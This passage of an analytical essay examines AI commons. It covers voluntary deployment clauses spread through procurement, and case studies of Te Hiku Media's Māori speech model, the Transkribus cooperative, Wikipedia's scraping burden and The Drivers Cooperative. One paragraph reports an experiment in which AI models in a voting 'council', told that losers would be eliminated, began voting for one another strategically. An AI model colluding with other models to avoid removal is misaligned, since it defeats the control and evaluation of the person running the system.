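Adopting these terms is voluntary, and the value clauses cost an organisation money. Participants discussed this problem on 6 July 2026, when the working group presented the scheme in Geneva at the WSIS Forum, a United Nations conference on the information society. According to CLEA's *Governing the Systemic Impacts of AI Where Regulation Doesn't Reach* (2026), a summary of the session, the main answer is procurement. A city that already buys AI can write the clauses into its tenders without a new law, and companies that want the contract will accept them. Each adopter can then require the same terms of its partners, so the terms spread as fast as business relationships do.

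How far the clauses spread depends on how many partners each adopter brings in. Suppose the operators of ten deployments adopt the clauses and each persuades two partners, who each persuade two more, and so on. After five rounds there are 630 adopters. If every two adopters persuade only one partner on average, the total never exceeds 20.

There is some evidence that developers will adopt voluntary terms for AI. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted responsible-AI licences by the end of 2023, five years after the idea appeared. These licences forbid certain harmful uses, so a developer who picks one restricts other people and gives up very little. The figure is therefore encouraging for the transparency clauses but provides almost no evidence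 about a clause that takes 20% of the savings.

Creative Commons accepts in *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) that its licences are insufficient for AI, partly because copyright law is uneven and often unclear. It has been developing CC Signals, which began as a way for people to express preferences about how AI uses their work, and now wants the project to shift power as well. Public alpha testing will not begin until 2027, according to Harris's *Advancing CC Signals* (2026).

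A second difficulty is bargaining power. Lenartowicz answers the objection that a contract binds only its parties by saying that each party can pass the obligations on. A national government can probably insist on that. A drivers' cooperative that rents a model from a large AI company has to accept the company's standard terms or go elsewhere. If it downloads an open-weight model instead, it may have no supplier to negotiate with. CLEA stresses that the clauses need no treaty or certification body because ordinary contract law enforces them. But somebody still has to sue, and the residents or staff whom a clause protects may have no right to do so unless the contract gives them one.

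Checking compliance is also expensive. For savings, Lenartowicz would define in advance what evidence counts. For emissions, she proposes a shared formula that estimates the energy for each computing job from the hardware, how heavily the job uses it and for how long. In another invented example, a machine that draws 700 watts at full load and runs at 80% for ten hours uses about 5.6 kilowatt-hours. That produces 2.24 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 0.28 kilograms on a grid that emits 50. The network would send more work to a machine on the cleaner grid, which gives the owner of a machine on the dirtier one a reason to misreport its location or load. The formula makes honest reports comparable, but somebody would still have to pay for the meters and inspections needed to catch false ones.

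All six sets of clauses assume that an AI system will run, and they deal with the terms on which it does. On 30 October 2026 Bauwens published a guest article by the French philosopher Alexandre Monnin on "negative commons", Monnin's term for things that communities must manage together although they would rather not have them, such as nuclear waste or polluted soil. The subtitle extends the idea to digital commons. An unwanted data centre might qualify, but neither the title nor the subtitle mentions AI, so there is little basis for counting the article as part of Bauwens's argument about AI.

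### From licence to Deployment Commitments

Lenartowicz published three papers on the scheme in 2025, under the name AI Commons Licence Suite. In her editorial she invited people with working AI systems to join a small group that would test the clauses on a few live projects. The working group at CLEA eventually had 15 members.

By the Geneva session in July 2026, the scheme had become the AI Commons Framework, and "transparency" had become "openness". The clauses were at draft version 0.9. The working group still intended to pilot them with startups, city governments and platform companies, and the head of the UN's AI Governance for Humanity Lab was interested in helping with tests. The group also showed how the six sets would apply to one existing open-source AI platform, which deliberately departed from the value clauses. CLEA presents this departure as proof of the scheme's flexibility,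 but a sceptic would also predict it, because the value clauses are the ones that redistribute money.

The framework appears in CLEA's record under a later name, AI Commons Commitments. According to the record, an organisation called AI Commons took over the framework in November 2026, under the new name Deployment Commitments. This is probably the AI Commons that, according to AI Commons' *Events*, began as an initiative in 2016 and has long taken part in the UN's AI for Good summits. Lenartowicz sits on the steering committee of a related UN initiative.

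That organisation has drafted its own licence for models and datasets, which is closer to Bauwens's original idea. AI Commons' *AMPL* describes an optional module that works like copyleft, requiring anyone who trains a model on data under the licence to release the model on the same terms. Another optional module resembles copyfair and requires commercial users above a certain revenue to pay into a shared pool. The drafters haven't settled how the pool would work, and they offer the licence as a demonstration, without asking anyone to adopt it.

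Lenartowicz wants organisations to adopt her clauses. CLEA's record of the project lists its papers, talks and draft standard, but no deployment that has adopted the clauses.

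## What cooperatives and commons have built with AI

Bauwens wants communities to have their own AI tools, but he hasn't set out how a cooperative would build one, pay for it or govern it. His co-author Kostakis has gone a little further. Kostakis and Tympas (2025), in *AI as commons*, name four foundations for AI under community control:

- **Open source.** Researchers and citizens must be able to examine a model and find its faults.
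- **Public funding.** Money should go directly to communities that maintain tools people use, and not only to universities that produce papers.
- **Democratic control.** The law should let communities decide what their data trains, and governments should favour commons-governed projects when they buy AI.
- **Social ownership.** Tools and infrastructure should belong to communities, because whoever owns a system chooses its objectives.

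Kostakis and Tympas think this is affordable because a small model trained for one purpose can match a large general one. Their first example is an experiment by the YouTuber PewDiePie, who set up a "council" of AI models that voted on the best answer to a question. When he told the models that he would eliminate any that kept losing, they began to vote for one another strategically. He replaced them with simpler models and the behaviour stopped. They stress that he could fix the problem because he controlled the whole system. That is a good argument for running AI yourself, but making a model is much harder than running one. Their example of making one is a radio station in New Zealand.

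### A speech model for te reo Māori

Te Hiku Media broadcasts from Kaitaia, a small town in the far north of New Zealand. According to RNZ, the national broadcaster, Te Hiku is a charity that belongs collectively to five Māori tribes (iwi). Te Hiku wanted software to transcribe te reo Māori, the endangered Māori language, so it collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in 10 days, with the community's consent. It then bought chips at half price, trained a model locally with open-source tools, and wrote a licence to stop anyone using the data against the community.

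After the ten-day drive, Te Hiku's training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the share of words the model got wrong fell from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku's own staff describe this work in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024).

Community control delayed the release of a new version of the model that had a lower error rate but no longer reliably recognised a regional accent. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. The new version often failed on this accent and sometimes split words into nonsense. The team suspected the 930 hours of English it had added to the training data. Its language specialists refused to release the model until the engineers had added about 90 hours of recordings with regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic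 speech that switched between the two languages. A developer who looked only at the error rate would have released it sooner. This comes close to a data commons, in which the people who supply data govern its use, although the decision was made by staff who answer to the five tribes and not by a vote of the 2,500 contributors.

The model now transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and mixed Māori and English with 82%, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). Te Hiku and a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, had earlier built an automatic transcription service called Kaituhi, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Te Hiku is also working on a pronunciation tool with researchers in Auckland. The government has funded a project that would use Te Hiku's transcription in a platform for climate research in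 Māori and English, according to MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*.

Te Hiku released the model under a licence it calls Kaitiakitanga, after the Māori idea of guardianship. The licence rules out some uses, so it isn't open source in the standard sense, and Kostakis and Tympas's best example therefore doesn't meet the first of their foundations. The model is closer to the "limited commons" that Bauwens described in 2024.

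A second Māori project is even more restrictive. Researchers at the University of Waikato trained a synthetic voice on only about 10 hours of recordings of one language expert. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) reports that they designed it as a template for other tribes. They haven't released the voice publicly and want the three tribes concerned to become its guardians. A Wellington company gave them web hosting and computing for a year, after which these will need funding.

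### Wikipedia and the companies that train on it

Wikipedia, by contrast, lets anyone use all its content. AI companies have trained on its articles, which Khattar and Kostakis accept is legal in *Mining the commons* (2026). Volunteers who write articles can't allow public uses while refusing corporate ones.

The companies' programs also put a load on Wikipedia's servers. The bandwidth that people and bots use to download multimedia has risen by 50% since January 2024, and scrapers account for 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. Small donations from readers pay for most of this. In November 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly urged AI companies to stop scraping and pay for a high-volume data service instead. The Wikimedia Foundation has since made deals with companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

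Some money now comes back to Wikimedia, though nothing obliges a company to pay for the text itself. Khattar and Kostakis are still uneasy about the deals, because a foundation that depends on a few AI companies can't easily risk annoying them. They propose a "commons levy" on heavy commercial use, with some of the money reserved for the smaller language editions, and a cap on the share of the budget that any one company may provide. Like copyfair, the levy would make commercial users contribute, but it would charge for access because the licence gives no grounds to charge for use. It works only as far as Wikimedia can detect and block the scrapers of companies that don't pay.

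Stalder (2026) describes a wider decline in *The Decline of the Digital Commons*. Thinkers of quite different politics once expected digital commons to widen participation and strengthen communities. In his account, digital capitalism partly absorbed these commons during the 2010s, while people kept sharing things day to day. The commercial rollout of AI, he writes, now threatens many of those everyday practices too.

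That could happen to Wikipedia, because someone who gets an answer from a chatbot never sees the edit button or the appeal for donations. The traffic figures measure strain on servers, not a loss of editors, so they support only part of Stalder's case. But if he is right, Bauwens has a bigger problem than unpaid contributors, because his whole programme depends on people continuing to add to shared knowledge. Open-weight models don't solve this problem, because their makers draw on the same knowledge, and people who put their questions to a model their community has downloaded don't visit Wikipedia either.

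### Transkribus, a cooperative that makes its own AI

Transkribus is software that transcribes old handwriting. A historian uploads photographs of letters or court records, gets back a transcription, and can correct it to train a model for that handwriting. Universities developed Transkribus between 2013 and 2019 with €10.6 million of EU research money. When the grant ended, they founded a cooperative, READ-COOP, to keep the software running.

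Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, several of whom run the cooperative or sit on its board, give the fullest account in *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (2025). In October 2024 the cooperative had 227 members in 30 countries, 235,000 registered users and 36 staff, many of them part-time. It had processed 90 million page images, and a typical model got about 5% of handwritten characters wrong.

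A person who buys a €250 share gets one vote. An institution gets one vote for every four shares, up to five votes, so a rich library can invest as much as it likes without gaining control. Members do attend the annual meeting, in person or by proxy, but turnout fell from 62% in 2020 to 29% in 2025 as membership grew from 55 to 255. Most users have no vote. There are about a thousand accounts for every member, though one university's membership may represent many of them.

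The cooperative's 227 members pay €62.50 a year as individuals or €250 as institutions. Their fees total roughly €38,000, less than the cost of one engineer. The rest of its income comes from users who buy credits and from large contracts with archives. Salaries had reached 85% of turnover before a small staff cut in early 2024 brought them down to 70%.

Members also pool data. The cooperative trained its Dutch model on 18 million words, including transcriptions from Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch national archive. Users can take their own transcriptions and training data elsewhere, but not the models, and READ-COOP keeps its core software secret. Terras and colleagues say that publishing the underlying model could threaten the income that keeps the service running.

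By Bauwens's definitions, READ-COOP is a platform cooperative but not an open cooperative. The secrecy that he and Kostakis objected to is part of its business model. It's hard to fault the members' choice, because a company with more engineers could take an open version and undercut them, which is the danger Meretz saw in shared designs.

### How many others are there?

Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI platform for others to use. They acknowledge that theirs may be an outlier.

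*Cooperative AI?*, an October 2025 report by Scholz and Tortorici, gives a longer but looser list. Alongside Transkribus, it includes CoopCycle (bicycle deliveries), Commons Cloud (online storage and office tools), Guifi.net (a community internet network in Spain) and PescaData (data for small-scale fishers). These are useful examples of shared digital services, but the report gives no membership or revenue figures for them, and making AI isn't their main business. *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI*, a magazine article by Scholz and Tortorici from the same year, adds some very large farm cooperatives. The dairy cooperative FrieslandCampina, for example, uses AI in quality control, and Fonterra uses it to analyse milk production. Cooperatives can clearly use AI, but using it to check milk adds nothing to a commons.

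Tortorici has also surveyed platform cooperatives of every kind. In a lecture in *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale?* (Tortorici, 2026), he reports 27 active ones among the organisations that replied, and about 60 that had failed. Fourteen of the 27 had raised no more than $100,000 since they began, and only three had raised over $1 million. The cooperatives named access to finance as their main difficulty.

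### The Drivers Cooperative

Ride-hailing drivers in New York founded The Drivers Cooperative to compete with Uber and Lyft, and launched it publicly in 2021. It is the best-documented case of a cooperative trying to build complicated software in a competitive market, though it isn't an AI company. Tortorici (2026) interviewed its drivers, staff and founders for *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*.

In 2022 it took in $6.1 million and completed 165,000 trips. By the summer of 2024 its revenue had fallen about 60% within six months. (The 60% figure comes from one interview. The article measures the fall against 2022, while his lecture slides place it in the first half of 2024.) It had nominally recruited some 12,000 drivers, but fewer than 50 were working full-time.

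Most members blamed the app. It had to match riders and drivers in real time, and the cooperative spent $600,000 on it in 2022 alone. By late 2023 engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, about all that was left after paying the drivers. Drivers lost trips because of bugs, and brokers could withhold payment because the app couldn't verify completed jobs. Engineers in New York charged $150 to $200 an hour, while the drivers who owned the company earned $20 to $40. The drivers eventually abandoned the app and took subcontracted work from a public transport programme for disabled passengers, using somebody else's software. One founder kept developing the app with engineers at a new company.

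Khafagy (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, blames the cooperative's fall on mismanagement, broken promises and power struggles. Tortorici found those too but puts more weight on the cost of the platform, though he accepts that one case can't show which mattered most. The next cooperative can write better rules to prevent mismanagement, but if cost was the main problem, it will probably run out of money too. AI tools have since made code cheaper to write for both cooperatives and Uber.

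The engineers fixed the app, and driver groups in Minneapolis and Colorado then used it without having to pay for a new one, as Bauwens hoped a common pool of code would allow. But the New York drivers had paid for much of the early work, and copyfair wouldn't have compensated them, since it lets other cooperatives use the code for free. By September 2025 the New York cooperative was using the app again, under a new board.

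### What a cooperative can afford

Running or adapting an existing model costs far less than training a leading one. Adapting a mid-sized model to a network's repair manuals might take eight chips running for a day, which would cost $384 at the $2 per chip-hour used in the estimate of DeepSeek's costs. A New York engineer would cost that much in under three hours, so skilled labour is likely to be the larger expense.

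Running DeepSeek's full R1 model day and night on a server with eight large chips would cost about $11,500 a month. Few workshops could pay that alone, but 20 sharing the server would pay $576 each.

Training a large model is expensive for a cooperative. Even DeepSeek's $5.6 million for one training run was about half of everything the EU spent on developing Transkribus, and the company's other costs were far higher. According to Terras and colleagues, OpenAI raised $17.9 billion between 2015 and 2024. It has raised much more since.

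Te Hiku and READ-COOP avoided most of this expense by training narrow models and starting from other people's work. Te Hiku used Nvidia's version of a published design for speech recognition, and READ-COOP adapted its newest engine from TrOCR, a text-reading model that Microsoft researchers published. Peers do produce AI in specialised fields, with tools that large companies give away, which qualifies Anadiotis's remark that they use AI without producing it.

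It is uncertain how long a specialised field will stay safe from general models, which can also read handwriting and keep improving. Tortorici asks in his lecture whether Transkribus is an exception or a niche, and whether it will last.

### Shared and decentralised computing

Communities might be able to pool their own machines instead of renting. Bauwens has a fellowship with the foundation behind NuNet, a decentralised computing network, but he hasn't explained what he expects cooperatives to run on it.

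A network of scattered computers suits work that can be split into independent pieces. If Te Hiku had 1,000 old broadcasts to transcribe, it could send one to each of 1,000 machines, which wouldn't need to communicate with each other. Sensitive recordings would be a problem because the machines' owners might be able to copy them.

Training a large model is much harder to spread across many locations, because the chips must keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the update from each machine is 14 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 19 minutes over a 100-megabit home connection and under a third of a second over a 400-gigabit link in a data centre. Engineers can make the machines exchange updates less often, which makes it feasible to train smaller models this way, but a leading model needs tens of thousands of the best chips, which volunteers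 don't have at home.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a commons differs from a market in who makes the decisions. A computing network becomes a commons when the people who use and supply the machines decide together who gets access and on what terms. If each owner sets a price and each customer pays it, the network is a market with many small sellers, even though it is decentralised.

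Organisations could also own the expensive parts jointly. Schneider's *Composable Commons-Based Infrastructures for AI*, quoted on the P2P Foundation wiki, recommends dividing the layers of AI among different owners, including cooperatives. One precedent Schneider gives is the Visa card network, which began as a cooperative of regional banks because the system wouldn't have worked if a single bank had owned it. But Visa later passed to investors, and its founding members were banks, which already had money.

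### Public money and public control

Public money paid for much of what Te Hiku and Transkribus achieved. New Zealand's government awarded Te Hiku $13 million over seven years from 2020 for a language platform, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The Drivers Cooperative raised about $1.9 million from foundations and crowdfunding in its early years.

The comparison isn't a fair test, since transcribing Māori didn't require competing with Uber. But it fits the survey, in which cooperatives complained most about finance. It also fits the history of BLOOM, the large model that came closest to peer production. Its makers trained it on a publicly funded supercomputer. Scholz and Tortorici call for public grants and community data centres, and think partnerships between cooperatives and public bodies are more plausible than complete independence.

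Scholz and Tortorici raise the objection that a community which lives on government money ends up working for the government. Under state socialism in many African countries, governments set up cooperatives from above, which became bureaucratic instruments of state control with little connection to their members. In response, Scholz and Tortorici propose letting a city take a stake in a cooperative without a controlling vote.

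Whether that would be enough depends on who can change the rules or stop a release. Te Hiku's specialists held back a model despite its better score while the state was funding the work. READ-COOP left its university's offices and servers after the EU grant ended and now runs on its own income. Public funding did not put officials in charge of the model in either case.

A more immediate danger is losing funding. Te Hiku's seven years of funding end around 2027, and Bauwens saw in Ecuador how quickly a friendly government can lose interest. Companies aren't clearly more reliable funders, and even academic research on cooperative AI can depend on them. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Can AI Be a Commons?* (2026) describes a project on the subject within a programme that the institute runs with Microsoft and a UN agency.

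The cap that Khattar and Kostakis propose for Wikipedia's corporate clients could also apply to ministries. A strict cap would probably have prevented Te Hiku from accepting its grant, so it suits an established project better than a new one. Terras and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, with public grants paying to develop a tool and its users then taking it over as a cooperative. This requires users who can pay, which is easier for archives and universities than for most of the communities Bauwens has in mind.
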